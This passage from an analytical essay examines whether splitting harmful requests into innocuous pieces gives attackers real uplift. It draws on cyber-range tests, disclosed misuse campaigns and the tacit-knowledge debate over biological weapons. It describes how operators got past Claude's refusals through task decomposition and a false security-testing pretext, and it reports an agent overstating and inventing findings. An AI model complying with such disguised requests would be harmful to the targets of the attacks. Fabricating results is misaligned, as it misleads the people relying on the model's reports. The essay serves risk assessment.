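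Overthinking may well be the main cause, but the researchers used the models' default reasoning settings and didn't test whether less reasoning would have helped. They also ran every agent in the same scaffold, OpenHands, which may suit some models better than others. If the stronger models were more suspicious, they may also have held back on some tasks without saying so. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest agents can do this kind of work when nothing limits their performance.

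### Success against a defended target

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests that ability directly. It builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and has models attack them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes the first model to complete a range named The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

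AISI's ranges had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

By December, models had solved a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

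This result weakens the objection that agents can beat only badly protected networks, but it does not show that they can beat networks defended by people. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network had automated protection but no security team or incident responders. It was also small and had no real users, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

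Neither range tested a decomposition attack. In both, a single agent had the whole goal from the start, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. The results show what a strong model can do when it does not refuse. An attacker who has to get the same work from a safety-trained model in fragments would face the losses that Sun's and Kothamasu's teams measured, and possibly others.

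Attackers also lose much of the advantage of quick, repeatable testing when the target is live. In DecompBench, an agent took less than nine minutes on average to work through a split task, and the researchers reset the system before the next one. An attacker can rehearse this way on a private copy of a network, but only as far as the copy matches the real one. A malformed command that would have delayed the agent by a minute in the simulation could alert the security team on the real network, and they might block the attacker's access before another attempt.

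## Recombination in recorded attacks

Attackers have given AI models harmful jobs in pieces, and the best-documented case involved live networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

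### An espionage campaign divided among agents

The operators built a framework in which some copies of Claude divided an attack into small technical jobs and others carried them out. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the copies doing the jobs could not see the wider plan. Software outside the conversations tracked progress and collected the results. This was a decomposition attack, except that Claude, the strong model, also did much of the work of planning the attack and combining the results.

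The group got past Claude's refusals partly by splitting up the work and partly by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. We don't know how many of the jobs Claude would have done without the false story, or how many it refused even with it.

People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator therefore accounted for at most about a seventh of the total time in each example. But these figures leave out the time spent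 building the framework, and a few minutes of an expert's judgement can determine whether hours of automated work are useful.

That judgement was necessary because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Still, many of these errors were quick to catch, because trying a password takes seconds. Software suits reassembly partly because it can be tested quickly, and in this case the operators could also test quickly against a live target.

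The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, and its main technical contribution was the code connecting them to Claude. Building this took a well-resourced, professional team, which supports the view that recombination is a bottleneck. But the team needed to build the framework only once to use it on about 30 targets, and anyone who obtained a copy could skip most of that work.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the campaign with other misuse of Claude. They gave a risk score to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The espionage group scored 100, the maximum, although it used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The researchers concluded that the group stood out for how it chained the techniques together. The score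 partly reflects Anthropic's own assessment of the attacker and the damage, so it isn't an independent measure of how much the chaining mattered.

About 69% of the other accounts used Claude to develop malware or other tools, but only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers seem to have got parts of their attacks from Claude and done the rest some other way.

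Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account of the campaign because the company named no victims and published none of the technical traces that security teams normally share to help others look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had said the attackers made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands of requests, often several per second. In 2026, models completed AISI's simulated network attacks on their own, which largely resolves the doubt about the models' ability. Those tests can't confirm that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in this campaign.

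There is also no baseline for measuring uplift. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude, so the most likely gain was the number it could attack at once. If "a handful" means five, the group broke into about one target in six. The rest may have had good defences, Claude's false findings may have wasted the operators' time, or Anthropic may have closed the accounts before the group finished.

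### A programmer asking for one improvement at a time

A smaller case is closer to the usual idea of a decomposition attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who used ChatGPT to develop malware hidden in a copy of a popular gaming tool. The attacker used each conversation to make one small improvement to the code. The attacker also planned the program, joined the pieces, and pasted errors back into ChatGPT.

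The attacker already understood the inner workings of Windows and so was a trained specialist. The finished malware probably reached some real computers, but OpenAI found no sign that it had spread widely and did not consider its abilities particularly novel. OpenAI judged that the attacker was trying to speed up development, but there is no record of how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT.

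Although the work was split across separate conversations, OpenAI connected the accounts, banned them, and worked with the company hosting the malware to remove it. A provider can therefore sometimes link the fragments of a single project, at least when they are pieces of obviously related code. Ordinary factual questions would give investigators less evidence of a connection.

The same report covers accounts linked to two known Chinese hacking groups. The users asked ChatGPT for help with scripts, system settings and research. OpenAI found no evidence that it had given them abilities they could not have obtained from public sources. Such groups may find it routine both to get answers and to combine them.

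### When the parts are ordinary documents

Combining answers matters much less in the fraudulent remote-job scheme that OpenAI also disrupted. People using false identities applied for programming and other technical jobs around the world. Their behaviour matched schemes that investigators had linked to North Korea, though OpenAI could not establish the applicants' locations or nationalities.

OpenAI identified two probable kinds of operator. A core group organised the scheme, automated CV writing and wrote advertisements to recruit contractors. The contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications, and wrote messages asking the core group about their pay. The operators also sought people in the United States to receive company laptops, which someone elsewhere would use.

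The core group planned the scheme, and people did most of the assembling. ChatGPT supplied CVs, references, answers to interview questions and solutions to coding tests. An honest applicant might want any of these, and each was usable almost immediately. The pieces had to describe the same invented career, but a template could handle most of that. If a CV gave the wrong dates, the scheme might lose one application out of hundreds.

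This case supports the accumulation view only weakly. The applicants combined answers into something useful for fraud, but combining them did not reveal hidden knowledge. The harm came from lying about who would do the job. ChatGPT probably contributed volume, since OpenAI had previously seen the same kind of operator use AI to create these identities manually and now saw them trying to automate the work. OpenAI could not determine how many applications succeeded, so it is not known how well the fraud worked or how much ChatGPT helped.

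Propaganda operations can produce many documents and still fall far short of their goal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network run by a French advertising agency that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. The articles were finished and already assembled into working websites with matching social media accounts, but most of those Anthropic found attracted little visible interest. The network might have found an audience later if Anthropic had not disrupted it early, but judging it by the number of articles would have greatly overstated what it had achieved by then.

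### The Las Vegas explosion

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army master sergeant, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion injured seven people. In the days before, he had asked ChatGPT a series of questions about explosives.

Kevin McMahill, the local sheriff, said there was "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. In The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025), he said it was the first incident he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

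Both statements can be true, but neither establishes uplift. The police evidence shows that Livelsberger asked questions and later carried out an attack. To show that the answers mattered, investigators would need to know which ones he used and what he would have done without them. According to Fortune (2025), he asked, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which he could easily have looked up elsewhere. He was also a Green Beret (a US Army special forces soldier) who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, and he presumably knew more about weapons than most people.

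OpenAI's reply also doesn't account for the time it can take to find public information. A chatbot that gathers it in one place might help an attacker who is in a hurry. The published police account doesn't show whether Livelsberger, without the chatbot, would have found the same facts an hour later or given up. The uplift was much larger if he would have given up.

It is also unclear whether this was a decomposition attack. People normally ask chatbots one question after another, and nothing in the reports indicates that Livelsberger divided up a request to get past a refusal. Atkinson (2025), in *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?*, found that experts disagreed about how concerning ChatGPT's role was. We can learn little about recombination from this case, because the same trained man chose the questions, combined the answers and carried out the attack.

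### Attackers who give the model the whole job

By late 2026, many attackers had less need to split their requests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend against cyberattacks, described the change in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agent scaffolds that security professionals had designed to test their own defences, and running them on cheap open models or on commercial models through access bought from illegal resellers.

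Johnson also reported on a conference talk in which an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found a weakness and exploited it. The model accepted the whole request and the agent divided up the job, so the attacker didn't need to disguise its parts or know how to divide it.

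Open models and resold access remove different obstacles. An attacker who runs an open model can often overcome its refusals, and no provider monitors the requests. Someone using a stolen or resold account for a commercial model still faces that model's refusals, although the provider will have trouble telling who is asking. Buyers of resold access may also get a weaker model than they expected. Anthropic found that one group selling cheap "Claude" access secretly sent customers' requests to a different company's model or another substitute, and stole the customers' passwords.

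Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported the NCSC's view that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker lacked. The agency still credited the scaffolds with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures and cost little to run. An attacker who can check a thousand organisations in the time it once took to check ten will find more that are vulnerable, even with the same tools.

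Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares four of them:

| Operator | Work done by AI | Work or decisions kept by people | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | A lead agent divided up the work and sent it to many others | Developing tools, reviewing results and some hands-on intrusion | About 50 organisations targeted, with data taken from several |
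| French-speaking activist working alone | Agents investigated targets, reviewed code and checked findings | Choosing targets and directing the agents | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | In one operation, agents did nearly all of the work | Setting general goals and seeking payment | Data taken from about 200 clients of one software provider |
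| Russian espionage group | Agents automated phishing, theft of data and tool maintenance | Choosing targets and refining the automated process | Mail records taken from at least eight organisations |

In these cases, agents did much of the planning and joining that the attacker would have to do under the recombination bottleneck. Some also checked the results. In a fifth operation, agents retested each reported finding to confirm that the access worked before adding it to a running summary. That kind of check would catch the invented credentials that troubled the espionage group in 2025. Still, the same criminals tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and every route failed.

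The evidence supports the claim that it now takes fewer people to run a large operation, which is narrower than Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One of the two students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security. With Claude's help, the activist built custom tools and used a previously undocumented flaw, but Anthropic doesn't establish how much the activist already knew. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. The evidence that automation let an operator attempt more attacks is clearer than the evidence that it made each attack more harmful.

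### Which attacks come to light

Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues included an account only if Anthropic had enough detail to classify what its user had done. Someone who asked a few questions, couldn't make sense of the answers and gave up would probably appear in neither sample. Such people may be common, and they are the attackers who should fail if recombination is a bottleneck.

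Recorded attacks would make recombination look more successful than it is if investigators noticed successes more often than failures. Suppose that 1,000 people try to assemble something harmful and 100 succeed. If investigators notice 30% of the successes and 1% of the failures, they will record 30 successes and 9 failures. The success rate in their records will be 77%, although the true rate is 10%.

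Recorded cases could also understate how often attackers succeed. A skilled attacker may get everything needed from a dozen innocuous questions without attracting the attention that a clumsy one does. If investigators notice 1% of 100 successes and 5% of 900 failures, their records will contain 1 success and 45 failures, a success rate of about 2% when the true rate is 10%. Nobody can calculate the true rate from the disclosed cases without knowing how likely successes and failures are to be detected.

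Large automated operations are probably overrepresented among recorded attacks because they are easier to detect. Anthropic says the sustained activity of the 2025 espionage campaign eventually triggered detection, and the NCSC describes the newer scaffolds as noisy and easy to detect. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* says the company focuses on patterns across many requests "rather than isolated model interactions". Looking for such patterns should help providers find split-up attacks, but a long campaign leaves more of a pattern than ten questions do.

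Agencies that collect reports from victims lack different information. They may recognise an agent from the speed of its attacks, but if a person got the answers from a chatbot and then attacked by hand, the victim's records may contain no trace of the chatbot. The NCSC's figures can therefore show a rise in automated attacks, but not whether decomposition attacks have become more or less common.

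Even the timing of the rise is uncertain. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered weaknesses. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise since September. The two statements are based on different measures, and incidents can take weeks to reach an agency. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) found that some security firms were overwhelmed by attacks they blamed on AI, but other firms disagreed.

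The companies' view of misuse may also be narrowing. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called their misuse reports a "brief window" in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). He predicted that within a year attackers would run models on their own computers, where AI companies could not observe them. He was partly right. The NCSC and CrowdStrike both report attackers using open models, but Anthropic was still finding major operations on Claude in August 2026. As more attackers switch to open models, a fall in reported cases could mean that safeguards are working or that attackers no longer need the companies' models.

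## Why physical weapons are harder to assemble from answers

Most attacks that companies and agencies have recorded produced software, documents or stolen data, which the attacker could test or use straight away. A physical weapon also needs materials, equipment and somebody to make it, so the assembler's task is different even when the answers are just as good. The same is true of harmless projects. Suppose the gardener, having finished the controller, decides to make glazed clay pots, again working only from answers to separate questions.

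### How making an object differs from writing a program

Feedback is much slower. The greenhouse program can simulate a winter in seconds, but a pot has to dry for about a week, then be fired, glazed and fired again, so the gardener waits about two weeks to learn whether a set of answers worked. A low success rate matters little if the gardener can make 60 attempts in an hour, but at one attempt every two weeks, 60 attempts would take more than two years. Testing twenty glazes in a single firing would help only if the gardener already suspects that the glaze is the problem.

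Failure also has worse consequences. A failed firing wastes clay and electricity, and runny glaze can ruin the kiln's shelves, but a failed attempt at a weapon might injure the maker or attract the police. The assembler therefore has to resolve more of the conflicts between answers before trying anything, which takes the judgement a novice lacks.

When physical work goes wrong, the cause is harder to find than it is in software. If a program crashes, the error message often includes the name of the missing function. A pot may crack because it dried too fast, had uneven walls or heated up too quickly in the kiln, and a beginner can't tell which by looking at the crack, though a potter often can. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay based partly on interviews with biosecurity experts, Olvera writes that someone working in an improvised biology laboratory could likewise fail for weeks before understanding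 why, if they ever did.

Materials also make assembly harder because they vary. Anyone can download the same piece of software, but clays from two suppliers shrink by different amounts, and the glaze in one answer may not suit the clay in another. A buyer who has to stay hidden has less choice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that export controls are useful partly because they force a covert programme to buy from scattered sources, so it may end up with equipment that doesn't fit together. The assembler then has to reconcile the equipment as well as the answers.

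Shaping a pot on a wheel also takes hands-on skill. A beginner can understand every word of a strong model's explanation of how to keep the clay centred and still fail to do it. Anyone can copy a working program, but a second gardener who gets the first one's notes will still have to find clay and a kiln, and learn to use the wheel.

### Tacit knowledge and the atomic bomb

The classic argument that skill limits the spread of weapons concerns nuclear bombs. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and bomb designers' recollections to argue that building these weapons depends on tacit knowledge. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make the weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the work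 of inventing them.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Much of the later dispute is about the words in brackets. A patient expert or a language model might still write down a skill that nobody has recorded, but better answers won't supply a skill that can't be put into words.

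MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts Soviet and British attempts to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet designers included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full support, but they still needed four years to produce a copy, a little more time than the Americans had spent developing the first bomb. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but its attempt also took longer than the original project, and the result differed significantly from the American design.

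Even expert physicists misjudged which part of building the atomic bomb would be hard. Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. A planner who has never built anything similar will probably overlook even more than Wigner did.

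However, the copying times are weaker evidence than they seem. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing the bomb's nuclear material in a country devastated by war, and no description of the design could have made that much easier. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, so their argument is stronger for reliable weapons than for crude ones.

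### Knowledge that belongs to a team

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. She attributes success or failure largely to how a programme organises people, according to the reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews with her reply. Knowledge spreads when specialists work near each other, trust each other and can admit mistakes. But secret programmes tend to separate their teams and may choose staff for loyalty, and people who fear punishment report results they never got.

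Her later article distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some is personal, and its owner may not know they have it. An experienced worker can pass it to a colleague over months of working side by side without either noticing. Other tacit knowledge is communal. A team creates it together, no member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

Communal knowledge may be the hardest kind for an assembler to replace. A strong model might answer each question as well as the relevant specialist, but the specialists had also learned how each person's work affected everyone else's. Separate answers leave that out for the same reason that the greenhouse answers left out how the vents affected the watering.

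Even experts can overlook how much expertise a biological weapon requires. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make one. He said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the stages one at a time, he thought of more expertise they would need at each stage, and concluded that it was not so simple. American veterans responded the same way. Experts' quick estimates of the threat may therefore be too high, although someone who lists every difficulty in turn could also overestimate their combined effect.

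### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

One Soviet case comes close to testing whether trained people can rebuild a weapon from documents. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a Russian institute that had designed a biological weapon sent extensive instructions and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. The staff then needed three more years to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, local conditions and their own expertise. The work took five years in total, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

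The plant had money, documents and trained staff, but they still failed until the designers arrived. However, they were trying to produce on an industrial scale, which is harder than most of what a small group would attempt, and they eventually succeeded. One of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asks how a programme as badly managed as the book describes could have achieved anything, and complains that the book doesn't clearly define success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she meant a weapon that could cause mass casualties. By that standard, only the American and Soviet programmes succeeded among the five she studied. A lower standard would include others, such as South Africa's, which supplied poisons for assassinations.

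Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had an estimated $1 billion, and its members included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult tried for years to make biological weapons. Members once sprayed what they believed was a deadly agent from a rooftop, but nobody was harmed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, attributes the failure partly to the difficulty of the work and partly to the cult's paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere, which was bad for scientific judgement.

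Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult for a study published by the think tank CNAS (2011). *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a CNAS news report on the study, describes problems similar to those an attacker would face when combining separate answers. The head of the biological work had trained on a different kind of microbe. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the cult's founder, so anyone who used their reports to plan the next stage was relying on parts that didn't work. Even light police pressure made the group shelve its programmes several times.

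The same cult made a nerve agent and killed 20 people with it in two attacks. According to Danzig, trained people could do the chemical work by following written instructions, but the biological work needed a "hands-on feel". This counts against treating all physical weapons alike. It also shows that a disorganised group can still kill people if its members happen to have the right training for one of the weapons it tries to make.

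Fox News' *Study* drew a more worrying lesson from Danzig's findings: persistence was the key to the cult's success. Terrorists need time for trial and error, and Aum's biological programme might have got further with more time. Neither Aum nor the Soviet plant could ask an AI model why a batch had failed. Their histories show that documents, money and trained staff were not enough at the time, but they don't show how much of the gap a model could fill.

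### The case that words are enough

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, answer that a model could fill most of it. They argue that companies' safety assessments have underestimated the danger because they assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a detailed summary by a writer at the University of Virginia, sets out the reasoning:

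1. Knowledge is tacit only if people can't easily put it into words. Once somebody has described it, it is no longer tacit.
2. What people call tacit knowledge in a technical project is really a collection of smaller abilities, such as choosing between alternatives, coping with practical constraints and working out why something failed.
3. People can describe each of these abilities, so a language model can give guidance on it.
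4. A motivated person with that guidance can learn the rest by trying, failing and adjusting.

Their main evidence for the last step is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who built a bomb after teaching himself from material on the internet. He planned the project, obtained what he needed, made the components and combined them into a working device, and his notes record one unexpected problem after another. According to the recombination bottleneck, a novice can't do all of this alone. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was more complex than the laboratory work they are concerned about.

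They also talked with three models from 2024 about a hazardous laboratory task, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones could presumably do at least as well if their safeguards allowed it.

The Breivik case shows that a lone amateur can do such work. It doesn't show how often amateurs succeed, because those who tried and gave up left no similar account. Biology may also leave less room for error than chemistry, as Danzig thought. And because Breivik succeeded without AI, his case is better evidence that written guidance can be enough than that AI guidance adds much to it. The conversations show that the models gave good instructions, but a further test would be needed to show that a novice could follow them.

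Other work supports the third step. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can study experts' decisions, work out the unstated reasoning behind them and turn it into concrete steps for novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that AI can provide some practical expertise that people usually acquire in a laboratory. Harvard's Belfer Center expects models to substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on computer-based tasks, suggests that models may be lowering the barrier that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described.

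A related argument is that attackers can increasingly pay for work they can't do themselves. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes, but disputes, the view that cheaper commercial services, easier tools and public data are reducing the skill that biology requires, a process known as de-skilling. Similarly, the gardener could buy ready-shaped pots and only glaze them. Laboratory automation could further reduce the skill required, and even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected it to do so eventually.

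A reader with laboratory experience replied to Olvera that she had exaggerated the skill involved even now. The reader argued that most of the steps she described need only basic coordination and first-year college knowledge, and that Aum was so unusually incompetent that we can learn little about anyone else from its failure. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it is a reminder that practitioners disagree about this.

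Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that such arguments define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that someone could write down. This definition leaves out unconscious habits and the knowledge a team holds collectively. She adds that a user without basic training can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a biologist at a workshop compares de-skilled biology to an airliner. Engineers build airliners methodically from well-understood parts, but very few people could build and fly one, because the work still takes a large team and a lot of infrastructure.

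*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports another objection from Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, and his co-author Thorne. They argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversations within small groups of experts, which models can't currently access. If so, an assembler with two conflicting answers can't rely on a model to identify the one specialists would dismiss. But the assembler could settle many such conflicts with a simple test, without consulting anyone.

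### Why one weak step can hold back the whole project

The two sides disagree about the outcome partly because they examine different steps. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* observes that AI researchers tend to look for the places where AI could help, while biosecurity practitioners look for whatever limits the attacker most. Both can be right about the steps they examine.

The table gives invented chances that a beginner will get each step of the pottery project right in a single attempt:

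| Step | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a clay and a glaze that suit each other | 40% | 95% |
| Working out how to dry and fire the pots | 50% | 95% |
| Getting the materials and the use of a kiln | 80% | 80% |
| Shaping pots with even walls | 5% | 5% |
| Loading and running the kiln | 60% | 60% |
| All five steps | 0.5% | 2.2% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of completing each of the five. The model greatly improves the chances on the first two steps, but the beginner still fails about 98% of the time. Perfect answers would raise the overall chance of success to only 2.4%. That chance can't exceed 5%, which is the chance of shaping the pots properly.

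The gain of less than 2 percentage points is also more than a fourfold increase. Among 1,000 beginners making one attempt each, about 22 would succeed instead of 5. That difference hardly matters for pottery, but it might matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, if 1,000 people really were trying to make one. People can therefore use the same numbers to estimate that the risk has barely changed or that it has more than quadrupled.

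Better answers also help more once something else has removed the weak step. If the gardener could buy ready-shaped pots, and this raised the chance of succeeding at that step to 95%, the overall chance would be 9% without the model and 41% with it. The same answers would then add 32 percentage points instead of less than 2. A trained potter who knew nothing about glazes would gain about as much, so a specialist with one gap may gain more from a strong model than a novice does. A model's help could therefore look unimportant for years, then become important when a new kit or service unrelated to AI removes the weak step.

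The calculation assumes only one attempt. A gardener who can see straight away that a pot is lopsided can start again, and 60 tries give them about a 95% chance of shaping one properly. But if the fault shows only after firing, each try takes two weeks. A weak step is therefore a much bigger obstacle when its errors show up late.

The steps may not be independent, either. A model that looked at a photograph of the lopsided pot might suggest what to change, which would improve the gardener's technique as well as their plan. In effect, Brent and McKelvey argue that good advice improves the weakest steps in this way, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it mostly doesn't and that some of those steps require a team.

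### What biological benchmarks leave out

Companies usually test the steps that are easiest to test. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. Four had apparently released nothing. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had scored almost perfectly on most of the public benchmarks.

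Some of these benchmarks resemble a science quiz. One tests whether the model can find mistakes inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could read the correct version. Ho and Berg had more confidence in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems whose answers aren't on the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access, and models had outscored them.

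That result supports Brent and McKelvey, because it shows that experts can put some practical know-how into words and that models can supply it. But as with other exam questions, the question's writer has already identified the problem, which a novice at the bench would have to do alone. Written tests also don't measure manual skill, access to a suitable laboratory, or the repeated testing needed to turn a design into a working object. In the pottery example, such tests would cover only the first two rows of the table.

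Ho and Berg therefore think that a low score is good evidence of low risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. They don't side with the sceptics, though, because virologists don't seem to think manual skill matters much more than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4, since nobody could rule out the danger. Models have since become much more capable, but higher scores on written tests can't fill these gaps.

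### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct test would have novices carry out a long, harmless project that needs similar skills. One group would have a strong model, a second would have only the internet, and a third would have an experienced person to work beside. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the group with the model should do nearly as well as the group with the mentor. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, it should do much worse, even when the model's advice is correct.

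The reasons for failure would be as informative as the success rates. For each failed step, researchers could record whether the model gave wrong advice, the participant didn't ask for advice, or the participant had good advice but couldn't carry it out. Better models should reduce the first kind of failure and may reduce the second by providing information the participant didn't ask for. If most failures were of the third kind and practice didn't reduce them, that would be strong evidence of a barrier that advice can't remove.

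Studies of individual novices can't test the claim about teams, but researchers could test it by studying companies that move a difficult manufacturing process from one site to another. Every new site would receive the documents, and some would also get a strong model while others got a visit from the original team. If the sites with the model got the process working as quickly as the others, that would suggest AI can now largely solve the kind of problem that held up the Soviet plant for five years.

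Laboratory trials with novices have begun to provide the first kind of evidence, but Ho and Berg warn that such trials could overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Researchers could overstate it by setting too easy a task or by providing a laboratory that the attacker would have to build. They could understate it by setting too short a deadline or by recruiting participants who care less than an attacker would. If a trial of a few weeks found that the model made no difference, both sides would find the result hard to use, because Brent and McKelvey's claim is about people like Breivik, who keep going until they have fixed what went wrong.

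## Human trials of written plans

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so many human trials end with a written plan. Participants work with or without an AI model to describe how they would do a task, and experts grade the result. These trials measure how well people plan and combine information, but nobody carries out the plans.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial works like a trial of a new medicine. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly divide them into groups. Every group gets the same task, the same deadline and access to the web, but only one gets the AI model. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose the model, and the researchers would mistake the effect of their motivation for the model's effect. Random assignment makes this unlikely, at least in large groups.

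Suppose 40 people who have never built anything electronic get two days to design a greenhouse controller on paper, and 20 of them can use a model. Engineers then mark the designs without knowing which group each came from. They use a rubric, a list of points a good design should cover. It might give three marks for a suitable humidity sensor and two for keeping it dry. The engineers also count critical failures, mistakes that would stop the whole controller from working, such as wiring a 5-volt sensor to an input that can take only 3.3 volts. One such mistake can make a design useless even if it earns 90% of the marks.

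Anthropic argues that a trial should compare the model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. Attackers can also download open models, so a comparison with the internet alone will usually overstate what a company's newest model adds.

### What the trials imply about decomposition

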